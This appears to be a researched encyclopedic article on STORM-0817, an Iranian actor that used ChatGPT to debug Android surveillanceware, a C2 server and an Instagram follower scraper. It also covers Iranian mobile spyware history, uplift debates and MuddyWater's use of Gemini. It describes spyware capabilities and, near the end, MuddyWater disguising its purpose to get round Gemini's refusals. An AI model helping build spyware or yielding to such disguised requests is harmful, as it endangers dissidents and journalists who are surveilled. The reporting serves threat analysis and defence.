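# STORM-0817: an Iranian actor's use of ChatGPT to debug Android surveillance malware

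## Iranian phone spyware and state hackers' use of chatbots before October 2024

STORM-0817 is the label OpenAI used for an Iran-based threat actor (a person or group that carries out hostile activity online) whose accounts it reported banning in October 2024. The actor had used ChatGPT to find errors in unfinished Android spyware and the server behind it, build a program that collects data from Instagram profiles, and translate the LinkedIn profiles of Pakistani cybersecurity staff into Persian. Almost everything public about the case comes from OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024), which first appeared as about four pages of a much longer OpenAI report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024).

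Phone-security researchers call this type of malware surveillanceware. It runs on a phone without the owner's knowledge and copies data such as contacts, call records, files and location to a command-and-control (C2) server, a computer that the attacker runs. The server stores the data, and in many designs the attacker also uses the server to send the phone commands, such as to fetch a certain file or switch on the microphone.

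How much ChatGPT helped is a question of uplift, meaning how much better, faster or cheaper an actor does a task with AI than with the tools it would otherwise use. If someone writing to a landlord in a foreign language needs an evening with a dictionary but ten minutes with a chatbot, the uplift is the time saved. A fluent writer would get almost no uplift from the same chatbot. Uplift depends on the skills and tools a person already has, and an Iranian spyware developer in 2024 had a good deal to work with.

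### Spying through Android apps

In September 2018 the Israeli security company Check Point described Domestic Kitten, a surveillance campaign that had run unnoticed since 2016. Check Point Research's *Domestic Kitten* (2018) counted around 240 victims, more than 97% of them Iranian and the rest in Afghanistan, Iraq and Britain. Judging mostly from the bait, the researchers thought the operators were targeting supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS) and members of Iran's Kurdish minority. The spying reached many more people, because the operators collected the whole contact list from each infected phone, along with the messages of people who had never installed the malware.

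The operators lured victims into downloading apps such as a wallpaper changer with ISIS pictures, a fake app of the Kurdish news agency ANF, and a counterfeit of the messaging app Vidogram. Check Point Research's *Zooming In On “Domestic Kitten”* (2018) catalogued 82 malicious apps found by October. Just over a third had Persian names, among them "Temporary Marriage", after an Iranian form of short-term marriage contract. Another 29% were aimed at Arabic speakers, and 22% had generic titles such as "Super VPN". About twenty had Muslim themes. The operators filed many of these in their own logs under the code name "Daesh", the Arabic and Persian name for ISIS, which is better evidence of their intended targets than the apps' titles.

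Many of the titles matched harmless apps available from Google Play, Telegram channels or download sites. Check Point inferred that the attackers had added their own code to the real apps. This tactic would have worked well in Iran, where sanctions have made unofficial downloads common.

The first report listed what the spyware took from a phone:

- text and multimedia messages
- call records and the contact list
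- browser history and bookmarks
- files on external storage
- the list of installed apps
- whatever the owner had last copied to the clipboard
- location and camera photos
- sound recordings of the phone's surroundings

A later version could also record video and take screenshots.

The app requested a web page from its C2 server, attaching the phone's identifier, and the server returned either "NoCommand" or an order. A "Get" order fetched data, sometimes a single named document or a WhatsApp backup. "Take" switched on the camera or microphone, and "Delete" could wipe a message or a file. The app compressed and encrypted the data it gathered, uploaded it and erased its own copy. The encryption was weak because the key was the phone's identifier, which also began each log's file name, so anyone who obtained a log also had its key. The programmers had misspelled "android" in the name of a component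 and "thread" in an error message. The campaign still ran for two years before anyone wrote about it.

In September 2018, Check Point said the identity of the operator behind Domestic Kitten was unconfirmed, but pointed to Iran based on the targets, the apps and the servers. Check Point Research's follow-up, *Domestic Kitten* (2021), linked the operation to the Iranian government outright. It reported ten campaigns since 2017, four of them still running at the time, with more than 1,200 people targeted and more than 600 successful infections.

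The follow-up's most useful finding on the question of uplift is that the spyware shared much of its code with KidLogger, a commercial program that parents use to monitor their children's devices. KidLogger's source code was publicly available on GitHub, and the spyware's developers had apparently started from it. So years before ChatGPT, an Iranian group that wanted Android surveillanceware could download a large part of it.

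The mobile-security company Lookout (2023) linked BouldSpy, a later Android spyware, to Iran's police command, FARAJA, with moderate confidence. It found more than 300 victims, including Kurds, Baluchis and Azeris. The first locations sent by infected phones clustered around police stations and border posts, so Lookout thinks officers installed the spyware by hand on phones taken from detainees. The control panel let staff with little technical skill produce new copies of the malware. This spyware, too, was poorly made. Its traffic to the server was unencrypted, and it contained non-working ransomware code borrowed from an open-source project.

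These were two of many. In July 2025, in a post mainly about a newer spyware called DCHSpy, Lookout (2025) wrote that it tracked 17 mobile malware families tied to at least 10 Iranian hacking groups, with activity spanning more than a decade. It said Iranian campaigns had also used ready-made spyware, including Metasploit, AndroRat and AhMyth. A few of the 17 families may have appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but Iranian groups had been using mobile malware for years before then. They have continued to do so, and Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, described another group that spies on Iranians through fake Android VPN and media apps.

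### What a "Storm" number means

The label STORM-0817 follows the format of a naming system that Microsoft (2023) introduced in April 2023. Microsoft gives each threat actor a weather word for its country or motive, plus an adjective to distinguish it from others with the same weather word. Sandstorm stands for Iran, Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea and Tempest for financially motivated criminals.

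Microsoft uses "Storm" with a four-digit number as a placeholder name for a cluster of activity that its analysts have only just found or do not yet understand. Before they give a full name, they want to know the actor's infrastructure, tools, victims and motive. They may then merge the cluster into a group they already track, or combine several clusters into a new group. Microsoft calls the placeholder names temporary but says they "may persist indefinitely".

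Nobody can tell an actor's country, employer or skill from the number alone. Microsoft uses the same form for spies, criminals and companies that sell hacking tools, and two numbers can turn out to belong to the same people. On Microsoft's public list of names, Storm-0842 became Red Sandstorm, an Iranian group, while Storm-0133 kept its number even though Microsoft attributes it to Iran. Storm-0817 was not on the list as of April 2026. The list covers only names that Microsoft has disclosed, so the company may never have published anything about this actor.

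Public information about the actor's identity therefore comes from OpenAI, which called the actor Iran-based and attributed the accounts to STORM-0817 based on information from an unnamed "credible source". OpenAI did not claim that the actor worked for the Iranian state. But in the same October report, it described another Iranian group, CyberAv3ngers, as a suspected affiliate of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

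### The disclosure of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, eight months before the STORM-0817 report, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed that state-linked hackers had been using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Western officials had been warning of this since 2023 but had given few specifics. In a Reuters story published by Dawn as *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia, Iran using its AI tools*, OpenAI's Bob Rotsted called the disclosure one of the first times, if not the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed such use.

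Microsoft already tracked the infrastructure of known hacking groups and passed what it saw to OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its services and closed the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described them in more detail. Several of the groups wanted help with phishing messages, which trick recipients into opening a harmful link or file.

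| Group | Link | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communication and radar; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; phishing drafts; reading up on known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the IRGC | Phishing emails; code; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; phishing content |
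| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies; fixing code |

A search that starts from known infrastructure will mostly find known groups. Microsoft called the five groups a sample, and the disclosure does not show how many other hackers were using chatbots through accounts that nobody had connected to them.

Crimson Sandstorm had been active since at least 2017, targeting the defence, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology sectors. It usually won a victim's trust, or planted a trap on a website the victim was likely to visit, and then delivered malware built with .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Its requests to the models matched these methods. It asked for phishing emails, including one posing as an international development agency and another meant to draw prominent feminists to a website about feminism that the attackers had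 built. It asked for pieces of code for building apps and websites, communicating with remote servers, collecting data from web pages, running a task when a user signs in and sending information out of a computer by email. It also asked how to switch off antivirus software through Windows settings and how to delete the files in a folder after a program closes.

Microsoft did not specify which of these requests the models fulfilled. It wrote that the group had used the models to generate emails and code, but it described only attempts to get help with the evasion techniques. In Salmon Typhoon's case, it reported that the model declined to help with code that looked malicious.

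Neither company thought at the time that the groups had gained much. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what people could already do with public non-AI tools. Its evidence was indirect. OpenAI and outside experts had earlier tested what GPT-4, its best model at the time, could do for an attacker, and OpenAI found the five groups' activity consistent with those results. It published no estimate of how long Crimson Sandstorm would have needed to produce the same emails and scripts without a chatbot.

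Microsoft said it had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques and no significant attacks that used the models, and it described AI as another productivity tool for attackers. Microsoft's Tom Burt told Reuters that the hackers were using the technology "like any other user". Amit Yoran, head of the security firm Tenable, was unsurprised. *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (Bajak, 2024) quoted him as saying, "Of course bad actors are using large-language models".

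Microsoft's finding is less reassuring than it may sound, because a hacker who writes ordinary phishing emails in a tenth of the time benefits without inventing anything. In a separate analysis, Recorded Future (2026) judged that AI had very likely accelerated Iran's existing capabilities in 2026 without creating new ones. The February 2024 posts bear mainly on whether AI created new capabilities, since neither company measured speed.

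Microsoft also proposed nine categories for hackers' use of LLMs, including "LLM-informed reconnaissance" for gathering information and "LLM-aided development" for work on tools such as malware. It wanted to add them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives defenders a shared vocabulary for attackers' techniques. The categories describe the kind of request, not how much the answer helped. OpenAI used them in its October 2024 report and sorted STORM-0817's requests into three of them.

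## What STORM-0817 asked ChatGPT to do

STORM-0817 already had spyware code when it started using ChatGPT. It pasted pieces of the code into its prompts and asked for help fixing errors and building more parts. OpenAI inferred what the malware could do from those pieces, so the public description of it depends on what its developer needed help with.

OpenAI filed these requests under "LLM-aided development", Microsoft's category for work on tools such as malware.

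### The Android spyware

According to OpenAI, the code could retrieve:

- contacts
- call logs
- the list of installed apps
- media files on external storage
- screenshots
- the phone's model and its IMEI, a number that identifies the handset
- browsing history
- latitude and longitude
- documents on external storage, such as PDF and Excel files
- content downloaded to external storage, including files that arrived through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and IMO

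On Android, external storage is the shared area where apps save photos and downloads, and on most phones it is part of the built-in memory. WhatsApp encrypts files on their way from one phone to another, but once the recipient's phone has saved a file to the shared area, another app with permission to read that area can copy it. The spyware could therefore take files that people had received through WhatsApp without breaking its encryption. The list does not include the text of chats, although a screenshot could capture whatever was on the screen.

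OpenAI called the malware "relatively rudimentary" and its capabilities "standard", without explaining either judgement. The list of capabilities gives some support to "relatively rudimentary", because it doesn't include access to text messages, the microphone or the camera. Domestic Kitten's spyware could use all three in 2018, and so can DCHSpy, the newer Iranian spyware that Lookout described in 2025. OpenAI also didn't mention any way to hide the app from the phone's owner or get it onto the phone. But a developer who had already written working microphone code would have had no reason to show it to ChatGPT, so the malware may have been somewhat more capable than the list suggests.

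Even a rudimentary program can do serious harm, because someone who has a dissident's contacts, call records and location can tell whom the dissident talks to and where they sleep.

The actor was using the code in two Android packages, com.example.myttt and com.mihanwebmaster.ashpazi. A package name uniquely identifies an Android app, and by convention it begins with the developer's web domain written backwards. OpenAI did not interpret the names, so any reading of them is guesswork. Google's development software uses "com.example" as the default placeholder for new projects, so the first package looks like a test version.

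"Ashpazi" is Persian for cooking. An ordinary recipe app, eJoyful's *Ashpazi آشپزی*, has the same name but no known connection to the case. The second package may have been a fake recipe app or a real one to which the actor had added spyware, as Domestic Kitten's operators apparently did with other harmless apps. It may equally have been an old cooking project that a developer reused to test the code.

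The actor also used ChatGPT to help write server code to handle connections from infected phones. The C2 server ran on WAMP, which combines Windows with three free tools that many ordinary websites use: the Apache web server, the MySQL database and a scripting language such as PHP. In such a system, the app on the phone sends data to a web address, where a script processes it and stores it in the database for the operator to view.

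During testing, the server used the domain stickhero[.]pro (the brackets prevent accidental visits). OpenAI published the names of six files on the server, several of which match items on the list of stolen data. The purposes in this table are inferences from the file names.

| File on the server | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| contact.php | Receives the contact list |
| CallLogData.php | Receives call records |
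| pdf.php | Receives PDF documents |
| app.php | Perhaps receives the list of installed apps |
| androidID.php | Perhaps registers each phone under the identifier that Android gives it |
| api/index.php | Probably a general entry point for requests from the app |

No file name refers to screenshots, location or browsing history. The general entry point may have received this data, or the developer may not have written the server code for it yet. All six files were in a folder called public_html, a common name for the public part of a web-hosting account, so the actor may have been testing on rented web hosting.

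### The Instagram scraper

The actor also gave ChatGPT code for a scraper, a program that automatically collects data from web pages, and asked for help debugging and implementing it. The code was written in Python and used Selenium, free software that controls a web browser. Developers mostly use it to test websites. A Selenium script can open a page, click and scroll as a human visitor would, and read what appears.

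The operator would enter an Instagram username, and the scraper would try to retrieve details of every follower of that account. OpenAI called the scraper "basic" and did not specify which details it collected or whether it worked. For a public account, a person could gather much of the same information by opening followers' profiles, but the scraper would have saved time, especially on accounts with tens of thousands of followers.

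OpenAI classed the request as "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques". Microsoft's definition of that category covers generating or refining scripts, including basic ones. The label describes the programming but leaves out its purpose, which was to gather information about people. The actor seemed to be testing the scraper on accounts including that of an Iranian journalist critical of the government. OpenAI did not name the journalist or give any information about the other test subjects its wording implies.

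A list of a critic's followers helps a state decide whom to watch. The UK Home Office's *Iran* (2025), which guides officials who decide asylum claims, found no evidence that Iran monitors the online activity of all its citizens. It described heavy but selective monitoring. Media organisations, academics, lawyers, activists and ethnic minorities were among the main targets of Iranian phishing and malware. The guidance also tells officials to consider a person's position on a "social graph", a map of who is connected to whom, when judging the danger a government critic would face on returning to Iran. A scraper that collects followers produces part of such a map. If the operator ran it on ten critics, people who followed eight of them would stand out from those who followed one.

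A nervous follower who unfollows the journalist remains on any list that the scraper has already saved. A British tribunal applied the same reasoning to Facebook in a ruling that the Home Office cites. It said that closing an account puts the data beyond the reach of anyone searching Facebook, but someone who has already exported the data keeps it.

Followers' names can also help an attacker reach the journalist, by suggesting acquaintances to impersonate. In September 2026, British, American and Dutch agencies jointly warned in the National Cyber Security Centre's *Iranian Cyber Targeting of Dissidents, Activists and Journalists* (2026) that Iranian state hackers research their targets extensively before contacting them on apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, often posing as someone the target knows. Once their malware is on the victim's computer, the hackers can use screenshots to work out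 the person's contacts, location and daily routine. The agencies did not mention STORM-0817, and the malware they described runs on Windows.

Iranian authorities have since threatened people just for following social media accounts. In June 2025, after the 12-day war with Israel, the judiciary sent citizens text messages warning of prosecution for "following or joining pages affiliated with Israel". IranWire's *Iran Warns Citizens Against Following Israeli Social Media Accounts* (2025) noted that no Iranian law makes this a crime. In March 2026, during another war, the IRGC's intelligence organisation warned people by message that it was watching who belonged to "opposition" Telegram channels and Instagram pages, according to IranWire's *IRGC Warns Citizens* (2026). These messages threatened prosecution under a broad law against "propaganda against the system".

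It is unclear whether the authorities knew who followed what, or how they would have known. The Dadban legal group told IranWire that the 2025 messages had no legal value and were meant to frighten people. Nothing connects either set of messages to STORM-0817's scraper. Relatives, fellow reporters and government supporters also follow critical journalists, so a follower list is a poor guide to anyone's opinions, and people wrongly put on a watch list may still suffer for it.

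### The Pakistani cybersecurity staff

STORM-0817 also used ChatGPT for non-programming tasks related to Pakistan. It had ChatGPT translate LinkedIn profiles into Persian for people, including some academics, who worked at the country's National Centre for Cyber Security (NCCS). Other prompts concerned the National Cybercrime and Forensics Lab at Air University in Islamabad.

The centre and the laboratory, which OpenAI mentioned separately, belong to the same organisation. The NCCS describes itself as a set of research laboratories at Pakistani universities, selected after a 2018 call for proposals. Air University houses the NCCS secretariat and two of the laboratories, including the one for cybercrime forensics. The actor was therefore probably studying one professional network, starting from its staff and one of its main sites.

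The laboratory, which also calls itself the NCCF Lab, says its main aim is to work with Pakistan's army, navy, air force and police and with the cybercrime unit of the Federal Investigation Agency. It studies how to extract evidence from social media, computers and mobile phones, including files that a phone's owner has deleted. Its website lists the people in charge and their research fields, which would have made it easy to start looking for the right LinkedIn profiles.

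The National Cybercrime Forensics Lab also advertises a tool that lets officials monitor social media profiles, channels, pages and hashtags. A foreign intelligence service might want to know about that tool, or about the military investigations that the staff assist. People who specialise in examining phones are also the most likely to find spyware on one. OpenAI did not say what the actor wanted from the staff, so these motives are speculation.

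The translations suggest that whoever would read the profiles preferred Persian. That could have been the person typing the prompts, a superior, or a client.

OpenAI classed this activity as "LLM-informed reconnaissance". Microsoft's definition of that category refers to intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities, and does not mention people. But Microsoft had already used the category for North Korean hackers looking for experts on North Korea, so OpenAI's choice had a precedent. Microsoft's definition of "LLM-supported social engineering" includes translation, but as a way to contact or manipulate targets, and OpenAI reported no messages from STORM-0817 to any of the Pakistani staff.

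### What remains unknown

OpenAI referred to a "network of accounts" without saying how many there were, when the actor opened them or how heavily it used them. The web version of the case study is dated 1 October 2024, and OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) announced the full report on 9 October, but neither date shows when the actor was active. The report's other cases have similar gaps, and The Washington Times (2024) observed that the scale and frequency of such use were "not fully apparent".

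OpenAI also published none of the prompts or ChatGPT's answers. It wrote that the actor "used our models to debug malware", to get coding help with the scraper and the server, and to translate the profiles, which implies that the models gave at least some help. It mentioned no refusals, so nobody outside the company can tell whether ChatGPT refused any requests or whether any looked suspicious. Many would have looked ordinary, since backup apps read contact lists, delivery apps read a phone's location, and a PHP script that receives a PDF could belong to any office website. If the actor submitted one faulty function at a time, each request may have contained little evidence of spyware.

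There is no public evidence that the malware infected a victim's phone. OpenAI described it as "still in development" and wrote that some of the actor's infrastructure and capabilities "weren't yet fully operational". The cybersecurity news site SC Media reported that the malware was "not yet deployed in the wild", which goes slightly further than OpenAI did, since a developer can try unfinished spyware on a real target.

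STORM-0817 has no publicly known link to any Iranian agency. A government critic and a laboratory that works with Pakistan's armed forces would interest a state, but a private contractor hoping to sell to that state might choose the same targets. OpenAI believed that nobody had publicly identified STORM-0817 as a user of AI models before.

As of December 2026, no independent analysis of the two packages or the test domain appears to be public. News outlets repeated OpenAI's account. OpenAI did not release the apps or their hashes, the digital fingerprints researchers use to find a file in malware collections. Without a sample, other researchers cannot check whether the list of stolen data is complete or whether any code from ChatGPT ended up in the spyware.

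## How OpenAI found and banned the accounts, and how much help it thought it had given

OpenAI began investigating STORM-0817 after a tip from what it called a "credible source", presumably the same one that linked the accounts to the actor. Microsoft is an obvious candidate because the label follows its naming format and it had supplied leads for the February disclosure, but neither company has confirmed this.

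The other two hacking cases in the October report also began with tips. The best documented case is that of SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), a source's security team noticed in May 2024 that the group was sending OpenAI employees malware in emails disguised as requests for help with ChatGPT. OpenAI's filters had kept the emails out of work inboxes. Its investigators then examined the infrastructure behind the campaign, found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it, and had ChatGPT sort, translate and summarise what those accounts had asked. OpenAI may have traced STORM-0817's accounts in a similar way, but it described none of the steps in that case.

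OpenAI also wrote that its AI-powered tools had cut some steps of its investigations from days to minutes. It said it had found one of the influence operations in the report through an internal investigation, so it could catch some actors without outside help. There is no public evidence that it would have noticed STORM-0817 without the tip.

OpenAI disabled all the accounts it had identified as STORM-0817's and sent indicators of compromise to industry partners. These are technical traces, such as domains or file paths, that help defenders recognise an attacker's activity. OpenAI also published seven of them, consisting of the test domain and the paths of the six server files. A company can search its network records for devices that contacted the domain, and the file names might help if the actor moved the same code elsewhere. But all seven came from a test server, and the actor could easily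 have changed them.

The report came out on 9 October 2024, and some of the press coverage was wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese and Iranian hackers use ChatGPT and LLM tools to create malware* said that more than twenty cyberattacks had occurred, "all created via ChatGPT". It also said STORM-0817's unfinished spyware had stolen data, and mistook SweetSpecter for a phishing method. According to SoS-VO's summary, *OpenAI Confirms Threat Actors Use ChatGPT to Write Malware*, BleepingComputer counted over 20 "malicious cyber operations".

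OpenAI said it had disrupted "more than 20 operations and deceptive networks" since the start of the year, including covert influence campaigns. Only three of the October report's eleven case studies were about hacking. The other eight covered influence operations, spam and other deception, including a hoax about a supposed Russian troll. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Iranian Hackers Used ChatGPT to Plan ICS Attacks* correctly described the figure as covering "cyber and covert influence operations".

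### What the ban could achieve

The ban ended STORM-0817's access to ChatGPT through those accounts, but the actor kept its spyware code, its server and any fixes it had already received. It could also open new accounts, switch to another company's chatbot, or run a freely downloadable model on its own computer.

A2Z, the influence operation that OpenAI found through its own investigation, shows how much a ban can disrupt and for how long it may do so. The operation ran about 150 accounts on X and Facebook, many of them praising Azerbaijan, and used OpenAI's models to invent biographies, analyse posts, and draft and proofread replies. After OpenAI cut it off in early June 2024, the accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Some started again in late August. A few of their new posts looked AI-generated, but the text had not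 come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI later linked A2Z's operator to an influence operation exposed by its competitor Anthropic, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025).

Other banned actors returned to ChatGPT. OpenAI twice banned accounts working for Stop News, a Russian operation covered in its October 2024 report. It also listed STORM-2035, an Iranian influence network, as "recidivist" activity in its June 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.

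The ban probably hurt STORM-0817 less than it hurt A2Z. A2Z needed a model for as long as it posted AI-written comments, but a spyware developer can manage without one once the program works. It is not publicly known whether STORM-0817 tried to return. OpenAI had conceded in February 2024 that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse.

### What the prompts gave away

OpenAI found that threat actors across its cases most often used its models in a middle phase of their work. By then they already had the basics, such as an internet connection and accounts for email and social media, but they had not yet put out finished posts or malware. Its first example was STORM-0817, which had a test domain and partly working code and wanted help getting the code to run.

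This is unsurprising for a product that writes text and code, and it is weak evidence of how hackers use other kinds of AI. OpenAI's more interesting claim was that AI companies can see things in the middle phase that others can't. An AI company can see an attacker's drafts, while email and internet providers may see the attacker setting up and social media companies see the resulting posts.

The STORM-2035 case supports the claim. In August 2024 Microsoft published a set of websites belonging to the network. OpenAI used that list to find related ChatGPT accounts and discovered that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. It shared its findings with other companies, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at users in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before.

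STORM-0817's prompts exposed parts of its spyware and details of the server behind it, because a programmer who wants a chatbot to find a bug usually has to show it the faulty code. Security researchers often get hold of spyware only after attackers have started using it, and Domestic Kitten had run for two years before Check Point described it. But OpenAI was reading STORM-0817's code while the developer was still fixing it. MuddyWater, another Iranian group, later exposed part of its operation to Google by using Gemini.

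Any estimate of how much ChatGPT helped STORM-0817 should subtract what the group lost by using it. The developer may have saved hours of debugging but lost a domain, two package names and the secrecy of the project. An attacker is exposed this way only if the AI company looks at the right accounts, and someone who runs a model on their own computer avoids the risk.

### "Limited, incremental capabilities"

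OpenAI ended each of the three hacking cases with a judgement about how much its models had helped. The wording varied.

| Actor | OpenAI's judgement | Does it concede a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| STORM-0817 | "Limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what people could already do with public non-AI tools | Yes, a small one |
| CyberAv3ngers | No "novel capability, resource, or information"; limited, incremental capabilities "already achievable" with such tools | Hardly |
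| SweetSpecter | No apparent "novel capabilities or directions" that it could not have found in public resources | No |

Read literally, OpenAI's wording implies that STORM-0817 gained something from ChatGPT that non-AI tools could not give it, and that CyberAv3ngers did not. The reason may be that CyberAv3ngers, the group with suspected links to the IRGC, mostly asked for information that attackers would once have looked up with a search engine, such as the default password of an industrial router. STORM-0817 wanted help debugging its malware, and a search engine cannot read a developer's own code and point to the faulty line. CyberAv3ngers also asked for help with debugging, though, so the difference was one of degree.

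OpenAI's judgement of STORM-0817 may be accurate, but readers cannot tell from the wording how far it reflects what this actor's prompts and ChatGPT's answers contained. OpenAI introduced the judgement as "similar to" its finding for SweetSpecter, where it acknowledged no gain. The rest of the sentence is almost identical to OpenAI's February 2024 conclusion about GPT-4, which it published before anything about STORM-0817.

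Across all its cases, OpenAI reported no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in actors' ability to create substantially new malware or build viral audiences. It called this consistent with its assessment that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, did not materially advance people's ability to exploit real-world vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not say which model STORM-0817 had used.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, rated its cybersecurity risk as low. The testers gave the model 172 tasks from hacking competitions, where the aim is to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. It could use standard hacking software for up to 30 rounds per attempt. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones.

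These results are good evidence that GPT-4o was poor at hacking when working largely by itself. They are much weaker evidence about STORM-0817, whose developer was already writing the program and wanted help with particular faults. The coding tests in the same document are closer to that situation. GPT-4o solved 19% of the problems on the first try in SWE-Bench, a collection of real software faults. It scored 95% on OpenAI's coding interview for researchers when it had 100 attempts per question. Neither test measured how much time the model would save a person working with it.

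### How well the judgement holds up

OpenAI was very probably right that ChatGPT gave STORM-0817 no new capabilities. The known functions of the group's spyware match those of Iranian spyware from years earlier, and the software behind its server and scraper was free and widely used. A competent programmer could have done everything OpenAI described without the help of AI.

But novelty is the wrong measure of how much help a weak programmer gets. If an app crashes whenever it tries to upload a contact list, a skilled developer may need an afternoon to fix it, while a beginner may give up, so one corrected function could decide whether the beginner's spyware works at all. Simple attacks can also do harm. CyberAv3ngers disrupted water supplies in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days in December 2023, and SecurityWeek noted that the group's attacks on water systems relied on exposed equipment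 with easily obtained default passwords.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out how the company would rate the dangers of its models, also took speed into account. A model was "low" risk for cybersecurity if any help it gave with attacks was meaningful only for non-programming uses, such as translation, and it could not itself carry out important parts of an attack. It became "medium" risk if it made operators much more productive at key tasks, for example by making them "more than twice as fast". The framework explicitly included low-level actors, possibly working for states, who used known methods.

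Translating LinkedIn profiles easily fits the "low" category, but debugging spyware fits only if the help was too slight to matter. OpenAI may have believed that it was, but it published no estimate of how much time STORM-0817 saved, which is the most relevant measure for this actor. The framework's examples of key tasks, such as turning a known software flaw into an attack, also don't include building spyware, so the case does not show that the "low" rating was wrong.

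A year later, OpenAI was more specific about what another group had gained from ChatGPT. Its October 2025 report described Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware development. OpenAI found no new offensive capabilities, but thought the group had probably gained "fewer language errors, faster glue code, and quicker adjustments when something failed". Glue code connects existing pieces of software. STORM-0817 had asked for much the same help, so it probably made similar gains, though their size is unknown.

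Researchers at the non-profit RAND have since tried to measure such gains in a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, about half of them with AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

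The speed differences and most of the completion differences were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The trial also tested breaking into systems rather than fixing a phone app, and it used newer models than STORM-0817 had. The trial is weak evidence in either direction, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI helps less skilled people most. If the novices' figure were real, it would exceed the example OpenAI had given for "medium" risk.

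OpenAI was also judging its own product. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) criticises the Preparedness Framework as "self-policed and self-defined" and warns that business interests could influence its ratings. The worry is fair, but OpenAI had limited incentive to choose "low" over "medium", because its rules allowed it to release medium-risk models. It also chose to publish a case that reflected poorly on its product. The stronger objection is that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the answers, so nobody else could check its conclusion.

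OpenAI could see only part of STORM-0817's work. It could read what the actor typed into ChatGPT, but it could not see whether the corrected code ran on the developer's computer, or any requests to other chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI reported finding several actors who apparently combined ChatGPT with other models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* quotes OpenAI's Ben Nimmo telling reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how threat actors use any one model. OpenAI judged only the help its own models gave, so STORM-0817 may have received more help from AI overall than the company knew.

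The judgement may have been right in 2024, but it does not apply to current models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the RAND trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real hacking knowledge. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its highest risk level, in its forthcoming model Astra.

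## What Iranian hackers have done with AI since, 2025 to 2026

Iranian groups have kept building phone spyware without any visible help from AI. In June 2025, about a week after Israel's first strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, Lookout obtained four new samples of DCHSpy, an Android program that probably belongs to MuddyWater, a hacking group with suspected links to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

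The operators disguised DCHSpy as VPN apps, which many Iranians use to get past internet censorship, and spread it through links on Telegram. The Telegram channels advertised the apps in English and Persian alongside criticism of the Iranian government, and one download page was aimed at activists and journalists. One sample had Starlink in its file name, the satellite service that reportedly kept some Iranians online during a government internet shutdown.

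DCHSpy takes much of the same data as STORM-0817's unfinished spyware, and also takes text messages, photos, sound recordings and WhatsApp data. Lookout's list of the data DCHSpy collects does not include screenshots or browsing history, which STORM-0817's code could retrieve. But DCHSpy is the more complete product, because it has working disguises and a way of reaching victims, neither of which OpenAI described in STORM-0817's case.

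Lookout did not mention AI, but it may not have looked for it, so this is only weak evidence that MuddyWater used none. But DCHSpy dates from 2024 at the latest, and it shares servers with SandStrike, spyware that the security company Kaspersky reported in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used.

### MuddyWater and APT42 turn to Gemini

Reports from AI companies give the most direct evidence of how hackers use chatbots. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes how MuddyWater used Google's Gemini model for research while moving from public hacking tools to custom malware. The new tools included web shells, which let an attacker control a hacked web server, and a C2 server written in Python. Gemini refused some requests, and the group tried to get around this by disguising its purpose.

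Google called the custom malware "an evolution in the group's capability" but did not say that Gemini had made it possible. MuddyWater had apparently been developing its own phone spyware, DCHSpy, for at least a year, which is a reason to doubt that Gemini did.

The group also exposed secrets to Google when it asked Gemini for help with a script that received encrypted requests, decrypted them and carried out the commands inside. The script contained the C2 server's domain and the encryption key, and Google used what it learned to disrupt the campaign. STORM-0817 had exposed a test domain to OpenAI in much the same way, but exposing an encryption key is worse because it may let an outsider read the traffic.

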